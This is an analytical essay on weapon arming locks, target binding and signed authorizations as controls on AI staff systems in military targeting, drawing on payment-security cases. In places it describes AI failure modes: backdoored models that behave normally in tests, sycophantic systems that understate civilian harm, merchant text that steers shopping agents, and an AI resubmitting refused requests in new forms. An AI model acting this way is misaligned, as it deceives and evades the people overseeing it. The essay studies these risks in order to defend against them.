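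A signature needs only one message for each release and can also cover the weapon number and the counter, but nobody can compute one in their head, so the private key has to be in a device. A designer can come close to Brewer's rules by putting the key in a small, separate unit that signs only when a person presses a physical button, with no connection that would let the staff system trigger a signature. This guarantee is weaker than the paper card's because it depends on the unit being separate and the button being the only way to make it sign. Engineers have to analyse the unit as carefully as Sandia analyses a stronglink.

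The lock does much less to ensure human command if the key is stored on a server that the AI staff system can call. Many designers would add an approval step, so that an officer clicks "release" before the server signs. An officer who enters a code supplies information the machine lacks, but here the machine already has everything it needs to sign, even if clicking may feel the same to the officer. Only a line of software makes the server wait for the click. A bug, an intruder or a system with enough access can remove that requirement, and the message that reaches the weapon will look the same.

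The ratio that compares a code holder with a guesser can also measure this loss. When only humans hold the code, a 25-digit code that opens the lock is overwhelming evidence that a human entered it, because the chance of its arriving any other way is negligible. Now suppose the code is on a server, and the chance of the server sending it without a human in a given year is 1 in 1,000. If a human would certainly have released the weapon in such a case, the ratio falls to 1,000 to 1. That is still fairly strong evidence, but nobody can derive the 1 in 1,000 from the design of the lock, because it depends on access rules, undiscovered bugs, and how the AI system behaves. Against an intelligent attacker, the figure is hardly a probability at all, since he will look for the one path that works.

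Two human actions may not reflect two human judgements. Brewer left open whether one person or two should enter the patterns, and he warned that designers tend to overestimate how independent one person's check is of another's work. His rules ensure that people take deliberate physical steps before the weapon can arm, but not that those people have understood what they are arming it for.

It is also uncertain how well rules from nuclear weapons would carry over to conventional ones. A bomber crew may go a career without entering a pattern in earnest, so a slow and awkward procedure does little harm. A drone unit at war might need authorizations every few minutes, and each one would take an officer's time. This delay matters under the competitive pressure that Torges describes, because a commander whose codes exist only on cards in his officers' pockets will be slower than an enemy whose codes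 are on a server. Torges is probably right that commanders will want cryptographic authentication, which burdens them little, but they have much less reason to want the rule that keeps the code out of the software. That rule also protects their control, but it slows them in every engagement to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

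## The case that control is lost before the code is entered

Even if a military kept every arming code on paper and out of every computer, software could still determine which weapons its officers arm. Officers act on what they know, and an AI staff system supplies much of that information. If the system reports a line of refugees as an enemy column, an honest commander may enter the code himself. The lock then controls only the last step, after the software has already determined the outcome.

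Rosen and Anderson-Samways put this view most directly in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They argue that AI staff systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not this software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken presumption that a system preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes the use of force. They write about human approval, but their argument also applies to arming codes, because a lock receives only the result of an approval.

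### Forty options, of which the commander sees three

The argument runs in five steps:

1. A commander can choose only among the actions he knows about.
2. He judges those actions by the facts, categories and scores in front of him.
3. He has to decide before a deadline, so he can't look for everything that is missing.
4. Whoever controls the list, the facts and the deadline can therefore steer him to a particular action while he chooses freely.
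5. The lock tests the code he then enters, and the code is the same however he reached his choice.

Suppose an AI staff system finds forty ways to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river. It shows the commander three and recommends the first, a missile strike on a bridge, with a confidence score of 91%. He reads all three, asks two good questions, picks the strike and enters the code. Nobody forced him, so the choice is real, and the authorization is valid. The weapon receives the same message it would have received if he had studied all forty options, so its lock cannot detect that thirty-seven were left out.

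Suppose the commander would rank the forty options from best to worst if he saw them all, and always picks the best one on the list of three he gets. A system that knows his ranking can make him pick any option except his bottom two by listing it with two he likes less, so it can lead him to 38 of the forty. A sensible commander would reject a list of his 38th, 39th and 40th choices and demand another. But he might see nothing wrong with a list of his ninth, fifteenth and twentieth, and he would pick the ninth.

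Another way to compare the system's contribution with the commander's is to count yes-or-no answers. Picking one action out of forty takes about 5.3 of them (the base-2 logarithm of 40). The system supplies 3.7 by cutting the forty actions to three, and the commander supplies the other 1.6 by picking one of those. If he then types a random 25-digit code from a sealed card, he enters the equivalent of 83 more. The code shows that a human took part, but it doesn't affect which of the forty actions the force takes.

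The confidence score may mislead him too. A score of 91% could be the chance that the object in the image is a bridge, that the missile will hit it, or that the brigade will fail to cross. He also can't tell from the score how the omitted options rated. One of them might have scored 90% and left the bridge standing for the civilians who use it.

Control can be lost before the code is entered even if the AI system isn't hostile. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that puts easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones because its training accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Another system might tell its operators what they want to hear and understate the expected harm to civilians. An enemy who can't forge a code could feed the system false sensor data, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests and misdirects attacks later. According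 to the memo, researchers have observed the technical failures it lists in experiments with advanced models. For military operations, Rosen and Anderson-Samways only judge it plausible that these failures would occur.

The deadline makes all these failures harder to catch. If an officer needs four minutes to study each option, he can study three in 12 minutes, but all forty would take two hours and forty minutes. In the memo's example, analysts have chosen a target when new intelligence indicates that it is about to move. They ask the system for other options that use only the forces already in position. It proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised estimate of the damage to nearby civilians and their buildings. The officers and a military lawyer then weigh the target's possible escape against the added harm. They are exercising serious human judgement, but the system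 supplied both the options and the estimate of harm.

### Definitions and the time to question them

Software can narrow a decision even before it draws up a list. *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* (Kamien, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, examines command platforms that merge satellite images, intercepted signals and operational records into one display. Each platform depends on an ontology, a set of definitions of what counts as a threat, a ready unit or an escalation. Kamien argues that contractors own these definitions in American platforms and can change them without notice. In his view, whoever controls the definitions controls which situations the platform picks out and which options leaders see first.

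In one of his examples, engineers have set the threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" to suit one adversary in one region. When a different adversary moves its forces, an experienced analyst recognises preparation for an attack and would call the situation amber, but the platform's display stays green. Because the definitions are proprietary, she can't show her commander where the platform's assumptions differ from her judgement, and if he trusts the display, he never asks for options.

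Kamien also describes how the definitions themselves can drift. An AI coding assistant that tidies up a program may rename categories or merge thresholds that have a meaning in military doctrine. Each change is small, and no commander decides on any of them. Kamien heads a company that provides intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in how defence contracts turn out. Outsiders could check his account of who owns the definitions against the contracts, but his prediction of how a commander would behave in a crisis rests mainly on his experience.

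The software that proposes a strike may also transmit the request for approval. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, helps operators identify targets and handles routing through the chain of command. An approver may then get the request and the evidence for it from the same source.

Witnesses raised this concern with members of Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, according to Military Times. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the human who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. In Ukraine, she said, AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.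 Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it difficult to determine whether any real human discernment preceded a strike.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A small change in a statistical system's input can substantially change its output. Two commanders facing nearly the same situation might therefore get different lists, and neither would have reason to suspect it.

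Some critics conclude that human approval isn't enough to make these systems acceptable. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it. More than 200 groups and advocates backed the call, and according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), they rejected the idea that a "human in the loop" is a sufficient safeguard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree that human approval is a weak safeguard, but they want to keep the systems and improve the oversight.

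### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force faced the problem that a valid order may not be a sound one. He had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam and was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. His instructors taught him, he later told Radiolab (2017), that each launch officer controlled more firepower than all the generals in all the wars in history. Only the president could authorize a launch, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains.

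Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. In its account, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". In Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he asked how he could know that the order was "lawful". The Air Force took him out of missile training. He appealed for two years and eventually had to leave the service.

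The launch procedure did not resolve his question, because the crew's comparison of codes shows only that a message is genuine. A deranged president could deliberately send a valid order that nobody should carry out. The Air Force screened its crews for mental reliability, but a crew underground had no way to assess the president.

The Air Force had a military reason for turning Hering away. An officer in a bunker has little information to judge a president's reasons, and crews that stop to judge them may fail to respond to a real attack. That leaves the president's advisers to check whether an order is sound before he gives it, and an AI staff system would work at that stage.

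A sane and lawful president can also give an unsound order if his information is wrong. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), draws on interviews with 32 experts in nuclear security and technology and presents their range of views without claiming a consensus. Several of the experts feared that an adversary could attack the president's sources of information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". The attacker would not need a launch code to fake an assault and provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to make the president doubt the warning of a real assault.

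One interviewee described the pressure on leaders who have minutes to choose among options that planners prepared long before. A leader who doesn't know how to adjust those options is confined to a few choices, which the adversary may be able to predict. Another interviewee worried about briefings written by language models. A model can produce a long, polished report instantly, and the president may assume that his subordinates have already applied their judgement to it. Before language models, a detailed briefing was at least a sign that people had spent hours on the subject.

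### The reply that staffs have always shaped decisions

Defenders of the present arrangements can answer that all commanders depend on others for their facts and options. Kennedy chose his weapon locks in 1962 from five programmes that his science adviser had laid out and priced, and nobody concludes that the adviser controlled the arsenal. The nuclear options that worried the NTI interviewee also came from human planners. Even Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who worries about AI's hidden influence on nuclear decisions, grants in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that some of AI's incremental effects may differ little from those of earlier times.

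Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the September hearing that if commanders decide in advance that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that humans have set. He also noted that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Mysyshyn warned that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI won't correct that assumption.

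The forty-option example is also weaker evidence of lost control than it may seem. A human staff with one night to work might think of six ways to stop the brigade and present three. The commander would not see the other thirty-four either, because nobody would have thought of them, and there would be no record of them. A commander may be better off with three good options from a wide search than with three from a narrow one. Shaw and colleagues list this among AI's benefits, since a system that quickly explores diplomatic and other ways out of a conflict could give a leader more choices.

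This reply shows that a commander doesn't necessarily lose control when someone else draws up his list. But he may still lose control to software, which could shape his decisions in ways that the usual protections against a bad staff don't catch.

### What changes when software does the staff work

Separate human staffs make different mistakes, and a higher commander can learn from their disagreement. Suppose a headquarters is ten times as likely to report preparations for an attack when they are real as when they are not. If four headquarters independently report them, their reports together favour a real attack by 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000 to 1. If all four pass the same data through the same model, the other three reports repeat the first, and the evidence remains at 10 to 1. A commander who doesn't know about the shared model will think the evidence is a thousand times as strong as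 it is.

Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule" for early warning, under which several distinct models vote. If three models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 0.7% of cases. But suppose an outdated database misleads all three in 4% of cases, and separate faults account for the rest of each model's errors. The majority is then wrong slightly more than 4% of the time, which is only a little better than a single model. Buying models from three companies helps only if their data and definitions also differ.

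Kamien complains that three programmes may define "readiness" in three different ways. To end contractors' control of definitions, he wants a joint board of officers, engineers and outside scholars to approve one authoritative set. Commanders could then inspect and correct the definitions, which they can't easily do now. But a mistake the board missed would reach every command that used its definitions, and there would no longer be conflicting displays that might have exposed it.

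Engineers who find a shared error can correct it everywhere at once, but the same central control means that a change can alter the advice in every headquarters overnight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Maven reportedly includes Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safeguards and made a contract with OpenAI instead. A military might replace the model inside a common platform for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice, and every staff that relies on the platform would get the new model at the same time.

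How often one model's errors would spread across headquarters is largely conjecture. Shanahan warns that small errors could cascade through connected systems and that nuclear decision-makers may not know AI has shaped what they see. He also says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Evidence is also thin in the wider debate over human control, which The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* calls "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". Klasing told the commission that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the target, but the Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike.

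The loss of people who can object is easier to foresee. If a chief of staff cuts a planner's option from the list, the planner still knows it existed and can raise it at the next meeting or tell the commander privately. If software drops the option, perhaps no person ever knew of it. The remaining officers may also lose the skill to work out an alternative, a danger that Rosen and Anderson-Samways call deskilling. Hering's case is a reason not to idealise the older system, though, because the Air Force removed him after he asked.

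The commission opened its September hearing with an incident from 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom and were shooting in celebration. A system that detected gunfire from a moving car could reasonably have listed it as a threat. Ellison could overrule that assessment because he had seen the man's panic himself. An approver who sees only what the staff system displays has no independent information to check it against, however conscientious he is.

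Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that a named individual answer for each engagement where AI helps choose the target, and that operators carefully review every target at each stage. That would restore some of the lost scrutiny, but it takes time, and the Pentagon wants AI partly for speed. Shanahan has a less burdensome demand, that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that a leader at least knows when to ask how software shaped the advice.

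Software could leave a better record than a human staff does. It can store all forty options, their scores and when it dropped each one, whereas people forget what they left out or never write it down. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for logs and readable traces of the system's reasoning, although Chapa warns that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. But the log would stay at the headquarters, and an ordinary arming lock would open without it.

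## The case for signing the target and not only the release

An ordinary arming lock opens without the staff system's log because the message it checks contains only a weapon number, an action and a counter. Someone who trusts the cryptography but worries about what happens before anyone enters the code may conclude that the code covers too little. The remedy is target binding, which means including the target and any limits on the attack in the signed authorization. Each authorization would then arm a weapon for only one particular attack.

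Banks and cryptocurrency firms already do something similar with payments. They also count their losses, so most of the evidence on how much binding helps comes from finance.

### Two orders for weapon 7

Headquarters wants weapon 7, a drone with a range of 200 km, to destroy a bridge. It could send a bare message that arms the drone, or a bound order that also fixes what the drone may do once armed. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, propose a record of this kind for withdrawals from a cryptocurrency exchange. It has thirteen fields, including the recipient, the amount, a ceiling on fees and an expiry time. A comparable order for the drone might have eight:

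| Field | Bare message | Bound order | Substitution that the field exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 7 | 7 | Somebody sends the code to weapon 8 |
| Action | ARM | ARM | Somebody turns a test into a live arming |
| Counter | 18 | 18 | Somebody replays yesterday's message |
| Target | none | A point on the bridge, within 50 m | Somebody steers the armed drone to a town |
| Time limit | none | 06:00 to 06:30 | Somebody holds the message back until refugees are crossing |
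| Force | none | One warhead, smallest setting | Somebody selects a larger blast |
| Condition | none | No attack if a train is on the bridge | Somebody deletes the commander's restriction |
| Rules | none | Rules of engagement, version 12 | Somebody uses an order approved under withdrawn rules |

Both messages reveal a change to the weapon, the action or the counter. Only the bound order reveals the other five substitutions, because the bare message has no fields for the values they change.

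Extra fields achieve nothing unless the weapon checks them. The drone would have to go through these steps:

1. The lock checks the signature, the weapon number and the counter as before, except that the signature now covers all eight fields.
2. It compares the time limit with its clock, and the version of the rules with the one a technician last loaded.
3. It compares the signed target with the aim point in the guidance system.
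4. Just before the attack, it checks the warhead setting and the condition about the train.

If any check fails, the warhead stays safe. This would stop a hacker who controls the mothership from diverting drones that headquarters has armed. With the bare message, he can use an armed drone anywhere within 200 km, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. The bound order confines him to a 50-metre radius, an area 16 million times smaller. He can get round the check only by falsifying what it relies on. For example, if he can feed the guidance system a false position, the aim point will match the signed target while the drone is over the town.

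Binding works better for bridges than for trucks, because trucks move. A truck travelling at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km after fifteen minutes. If the order has to stay valid that long, the signed circle needs a radius of 10 km, which gives it 40,000 times the area of the circle around the bridge. The commander could instead sign a description, such as a rocket launcher of a certain type inside that circle. Software on the drone would determine which vehicle fits the description, and the signature would not guarantee that it does so correctly. The condition about the train has the same weakness. The signature shows that the condition arrived intact, but a camera and an image classifier determine whether there is a train.

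Each added field also creates another way for the weapon to reject a genuine order, so the generals who resisted the locks of 1962 would have had more grounds to object here. For example, a clock that runs ten minutes slow could keep the drone from attacking during the first ten minutes of its window.

### An error that nobody can alter

Target binding protects whatever is in the target field, including a mistake. If the staff system matches a new image to an outdated map, it may enter the coordinates of a clinic and label them as a command post. The commander reads the label, approves the strike and signs the order with his key. The weapon's checks then pass, because the signature is valid and the aim point matches the signed target to the metre.

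The signature hinders even people who want to correct the mistake. Suppose an officer at a relay station knows the town and recognises the clinic. If the order is bound, he can refuse to pass it on or call headquarters, but correcting the coordinates himself would invalidate the signature. With a bare message, the drone's crew could move the aim point at his request and use the same authorization.

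Adding more fields, like using a longer code, doesn't catch an order that had the wrong target from the start. Such an order passes the signature check just as one with the right target does.

Binding the release to a target gives other people and devices something to compare. A weapon with a no-strike list on board could refuse the clinic's coordinates, which it could not do if it had received only the word ARM. A commander who suspects drift could plot six weeks of signed targets on a map, which would be impossible with a list of identical ARM commands. After a wrong strike, investigators could establish which coordinates were signed with the commander's key and whether the weapon went there. But the no-strike list helps prevent an error only if it has a separate source. If the staff system maintains the list from the same outdated map, the clinic will be missing from it.

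### What you see is what you sign

Even a careful commander reads only a screen, while his key signs a string of bytes that a program has prepared. *A Framework for Secure Digital Administration (2019)* uses the established phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the property he needs, meaning that the user sees exactly the data he is going to sign and nothing else. To provide this, the signing equipment must be able to interpret the data and must reject any data with parts that its display does not recognise.

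Here m is the data and D(m) is what an honest display shows when it receives m. Malicious software can break the property by showing the signer D(m₁) while the key signs m₂. An honest display can also break it by showing too little detail. If D(m₁) = D(m₂) for two orders with different effects, the signer can't tell which one he is approving. For example, a screen that rounds coordinates to a hundredth of a degree can show the same numbers for a barracks and a hospital a kilometre apart.

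According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), most mainstream cryptocurrency wallets show only limited details, such as a token symbol, a recipient's address or an amount. Machines can readily check the signatures, but users often see only fragments of what they are authorizing.

The theft from the exchange Bybit shows how a false display can lead people to sign something they didn't intend. The FBI (2025) held North Korea responsible for the theft, which took about $1.5 billion in virtual assets on or about 21 February 2025. The wallet needed approvals from several people. According to Syed and colleagues, the attackers compromised a developer's machine at the wallet provider and altered the signers' interface. The signers saw what appeared to be a routine transfer, but the data their keys signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

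At Bybit, authorized people used their own keys to approve a different transaction from the one on their screens. Nobody broke the cryptography or forged an approval. Requiring several people to sign gave little protection because they all relied on the same interface. Two officers who read a target from the same application would be just as exposed.

An older proposal, *FIDO2 With Two Displays (2022)*, guards against a screen that shows false data by adding a second screen. The user enters a transaction in a browser, and the browser answers a random challenge from the server. The server then sends the transaction data and a fresh challenge to a separate device, which shows the data to the user. After the user confirms, the device signs both the challenge and the data. The server accepts the transaction only if both exchanges succeed and the device signed the correct data. An attacker who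 controls the browser can still change the payee, but the user can notice the change on the second screen.

A commander could have a similar device, with a small screen that shows the weapon, the target on a map, the time limit and the conditions. It would need its own software, simple enough for engineers to inspect, and the AI staff system would need to be unable to write to its screen. The device would reveal a change to the coordinates between the briefing and the signature. But if the briefing itself wrongly gave the clinic's coordinates, the device would display those, and the commander would see the numbers he expected.

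### A payee that the thief chose

The Bybit theft was the largest in cryptocurrency until 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Most of the money left within 20 minutes, according to Financial Express' *Binance hack*. The first reports did not establish the exact cause. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reported that Binance had not identified a leak of private keys. International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained* reported that TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that Binance wallets on ten blockchains had produced valid signatures for the attacker. TRM thought the most likely explanation was that the attacker could make Binance's signing system approve any transaction the attacker chose.

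An ordinary cryptocurrency transfer already has a form of target binding. Its signature covers the recipient and the amount, so nobody can redirect the payment after it is signed. If TRM is right, this did not protect Binance, because the attacker could choose the recipient before the system signed.

Syed and colleagues wrote their proposal in response to this theft, though they do not claim that it would have prevented it. They want the customer's instruction to reach the signers by a route that the exchange's own servers don't control:

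1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network to an independent service. The service signs a record of these details and sends it directly to the parties that check withdrawals.
2. The exchange's server prepares the transaction.
3. A checking party decodes the exact bytes of the transaction and compares their effects with the customer's record. If anything differs or is unclear, it holds the withdrawal.
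4. It asks a separate service to mark the record as used and to charge the amount against a spending cap.
5. The signers repeat the comparison and sign.

In this scheme, a hacked server can still propose a payment to a thief, but the payment won't match anything the customer confirmed. Syed and colleagues tested the rules with a small program and artificial records. The program rejected all 1,200 improper requests and accepted all 3,000 proper ones, and simultaneous requests never exceeded the cap. When they compromised the service that records the customer's intent, malicious requests passed, and only the cap limited the loss. The test shows that the rules are consistent with one another, but it did not involve a real exchange, real transactions or an attacker trying to get around them.

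The military equivalent of the independent service would be a channel through which the commander names the target himself, without using the staff system. Retyping the coordinates would reveal any changes software made to them later. But if he copies them from the staff system's briefing, his record isn't independent because it has the same source as the order, much as in the test with the compromised service.

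### Evidence from bank payments

European bank payments test binding on a much larger scale. EU technical standards require the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes, a requirement regulators call dynamic linking. If malware inserts a thief's account number after the customer has confirmed a payment, the code is no longer valid and the payment fails. Dynamic linking does not stop a thief who phones the customer, pretends to be the bank and persuades her to move her savings, because she confirms the thief's account number herself and the code is valid for that account.

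The latest figures come from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank. In December 2025, the EBA (2025) reported that strong customer authentication, which includes dynamic linking, remained effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, especially in card payments. Fraud was stable at around 0.002% of transaction value, or €2 in every €100,000, but total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

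Credit transfers account for most of the increase. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the report puts credit-transfer fraud at €2.5 billion, up 24% in a year, and card payment fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. These rounded figures imply increases of nearly €500 million and about €50 million respectively. Criminals obtained more than half of the credit-transfer money by manipulating the payer, a share that had risen sharply since 2023 (Payment Expert, 2025). Customers who authenticated correctly therefore sent criminals more than €1.25 billion in 2024. Manipulation was the main type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly all the reporting countries (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

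These figures fit the view that binding protects against alteration but not deception, but they don't isolate the effect of binding. Strong customer authentication also requires a second proof of identity, and some payments are exempt from it. A&O Shearman suggests that card fraudsters may be exploiting the exemptions. The EBA describes fraudsters as adapting, and some probably turned to deception because the stronger checks made other methods harder. If so, the amount lost to deception partly reflects how well the checks work. An enemy who could no longer redirect a weapon would likewise have more reason to deceive the people and software that choose its targets.

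The analogy with weapons is weakest on what the signer knows independently. A bank customer usually decides whom to pay before opening the app, so she can check the screen against her own information. A commander may first hear of a target from the staff system that then drafts the order. An account number is also a better identifier than coordinates. It refers to the same account all day, but while a strike order is still valid, the unit at the coordinates can drive off and a family can take shelter there.

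Banks also learn about many of their errors, because customers notice missing money and complain. The people in a wrongly chosen building may be dead, and the attacker may never investigate, so no comparable error rate exists for strikes. Some payments can even be stopped after they are sent, but a military can't reverse a strike once the warhead has exploded. Binance and its partners located about $3 billion in frozen assets after the October theft, according to Financial Express.

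Binding might work better for weapons than for bank payments in one respect. Fraudsters can phone millions of bank customers until someone believes them. Far fewer people release weapons, and a military can train them, restrict who contacts them and require a second source for each target. But those measures would be part of the procedure around the lock, and a force could adopt them without binding the release to a target.

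### Signed mandates for software that spends money

Shopping software is bringing payments closer to the military case, because an AI agent may now choose the goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to keep a signed trail from the customer's wish to the payment. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision (2026)* describes three signed credentials, which AP2 calls mandates:

- **Intent Mandate:** the user, or software acting for the user, signs a goal in ordinary language, such as a certain running shoe in size 10.
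- **Cart Mandate:** the shopping agent collects offers from merchants and fills a cart with those it ranks highest. The chosen merchant signs the cart.
- **Payment Mandate:** the user's wallet authorizes a particular payment method for that cart.

The designers have dealt with many of the substitutions that a bare message allows. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols (2026)* notes that mandates have explicit expiry times. *Beyond the Mandate (2026)* examines a version that puts a hash of the merchant's signed checkout into both the payment mandate and a matching checkout mandate, so the payment mandate fails verification if someone tries to use it for another checkout. The AP2 specification also covers how mandates can be used as evidence in a dispute, much as investigators could use a signed target.

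The offers are harder to secure. Merchants write the descriptions that the agent reads before it ranks the offers, and a dishonest merchant can include text meant to influence the agent. If the agent picks his overpriced shoes, the merchant signs the cart, the wallet signs the payment, and every hash matches. *Whispers of Wealth (2026)* notes more generally that AP2 enforces cryptographic correctness but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Like the merchant, an enemy who sets out decoys supplies some of what the targeting software reads before it drafts an order, even though he can't sign the order himself.

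A user can also sign a mandate that doesn't specify the complete purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, distinguishes open from closed mandates. An open mandate contains the user's goals and limits, such as a budget, while a closed one authorizes a specific amount for a final checkout. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI (2025)*, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself for tasks the user has approved in advance, if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly. A commander who signed the equivalent of an open mandate would be signing only his limits and letting the software fill in the target field.

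Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and released a version that supports payments while the human is absent. In April 2026, the alliance announced work on common specifications that draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Engineers who want to adapt signed mandates for weapons will therefore have a growing number of tested formats to work from, although most were designed for refundable purchases.

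### Several checks on one engagement

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of signed limits to military command. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a design for controlling AI agents through legal documents that pair ordinary text with executable rules. Outside the AI model, a "legal interlock" checks each proposed act against the rules before it happens. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to another control system. For a military system, the documents would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan.

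AULA can require approval from several interlocks before certain kinds of engagement. A "conjunction clause" lists the interlocks, such as one for the commander and one for a legal officer, each with a separate administrator. Each interlock releases its share of a credential only after its own check allows the engagement. The engagement proceeds once enough shares are combined, and the clause can require all of them.

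Simple arithmetic can split a code into two shares that are each useless alone, though AULA may use a different method. To split a 25-digit code K, a trusted device picks a random 25-digit number s₁ for the commander's interlock and gives the legal officer's interlock s₂ = K − s₁, adding 10²⁵ if the result is negative. Adding the shares and dropping any 26th digit restores K. Someone who steals only s₁ learns nothing about K, because every possible code corresponds to some value of s₂ and is still equally likely.

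An intruder who takes over one interlock therefore can't authorize the engagement. But separately administered interlocks can still rely on the same information. AULA would register intelligence data and reject any that fails a check of its origin or integrity. An image of the clinic would pass because it came from the registered sensor and nobody altered it. If both interlocks then accept the staff system's label of "command post" for the clinic, both can allow the strike.

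AULA also ties a person's approval to a specific act. When an interlock escalates an act, the responsible person receives a "committed act specification", and if they approve it, the interlock executes only that act. The AI agent can't obtain consent for one strike and carry out another, provided the officer's screen shows the specification faithfully. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved how to present these specifications at the volume and speed the system would produce them. They also say that the architecture does not cover the quality of the person's judgement. If an officer approves a strike without evaluating it, AULA records the approval under the officer's name but does not prevent the strike.

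The commander and the legal officer would still have to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The written rules can also fail, and Blycha and colleagues warn that badly drafted instruments may do more harm than they prevent. They say their claims about preventing particular failures are design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but the results are unpublished.

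Blycha and colleagues work through a military example, a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A chip on board tests each manoeuvre against the mission plan, even when the drone has no link to headquarters, and the drone loses its authority at the limits the plan sets. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They have not yet reported how much delay the interlock adds to each act, which would matter a great deal in an engagement that lasts seconds.

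## What a lock stops when an AI system requests, relays or issues the order

Target binding protects an order from the moment somebody signs it until the weapon acts on it. How far that keeps an AI staff system in check depends on whether the system drafts requests for a human who holds the key, carries signed orders to the weapon, or holds a key and signs orders itself. The three views of arming locks begin to disagree here. The case for locks is strongest when software can only request an order, though critics reply that requests are enough to steer a commander. Signing the target helps most when software relays the order from the commander to the weapon. When software holds the key, even a perfect lock is poor evidence that a human gave the order.

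One order can illustrate all three arrangements. A brigade commander wants drone 7 to destroy an enemy radar on a hill before friendly helicopters fly past at 07:00. The order contains the drone's number, the action, a counter (19), the radar's position and a time window of 06:00 to 06:30. The drone's lock holds the public key needed to check the order's signature.

### Requesting: the machine drafts and a human signs

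The AI staff system finds the radar in a satellite image, matches it with an intercepted signal, picks drone 7 and drafts the order, but it has no signing key. The commander reads the draft on a separate device and presses a button, and the device signs the order. The drone checks the signature and the other fields, then arms.

The staff system might send drone 7 an order while the commander is asleep, because of a bug, an intruder, or a model with aims its makers never intended. The drone stays inert because the message has no valid signature. As with the intent signal, the lock works without anyone having to predict the failure.

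The lock does not protect against a request that is wrong but convincing. If the staff system labels a civilian weather radar on the hill as military, the commander may sign in good faith. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) therefore call for stricter oversight of any AI that advises on lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

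An AI system that can only request an order can resubmit a request after it is refused. If a commander refuses a certain bad request nine times out of ten, and the system submits it in ten different forms, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This assumes the commander judges each form independently, and experiments would have to measure how often real approvers catch bad requests. Refusals leave no trace at the weapon, because they produce no message for the lock to check. To expose repeated requests, a headquarters would have to log refusals by target and show the log to whoever reads the next request.

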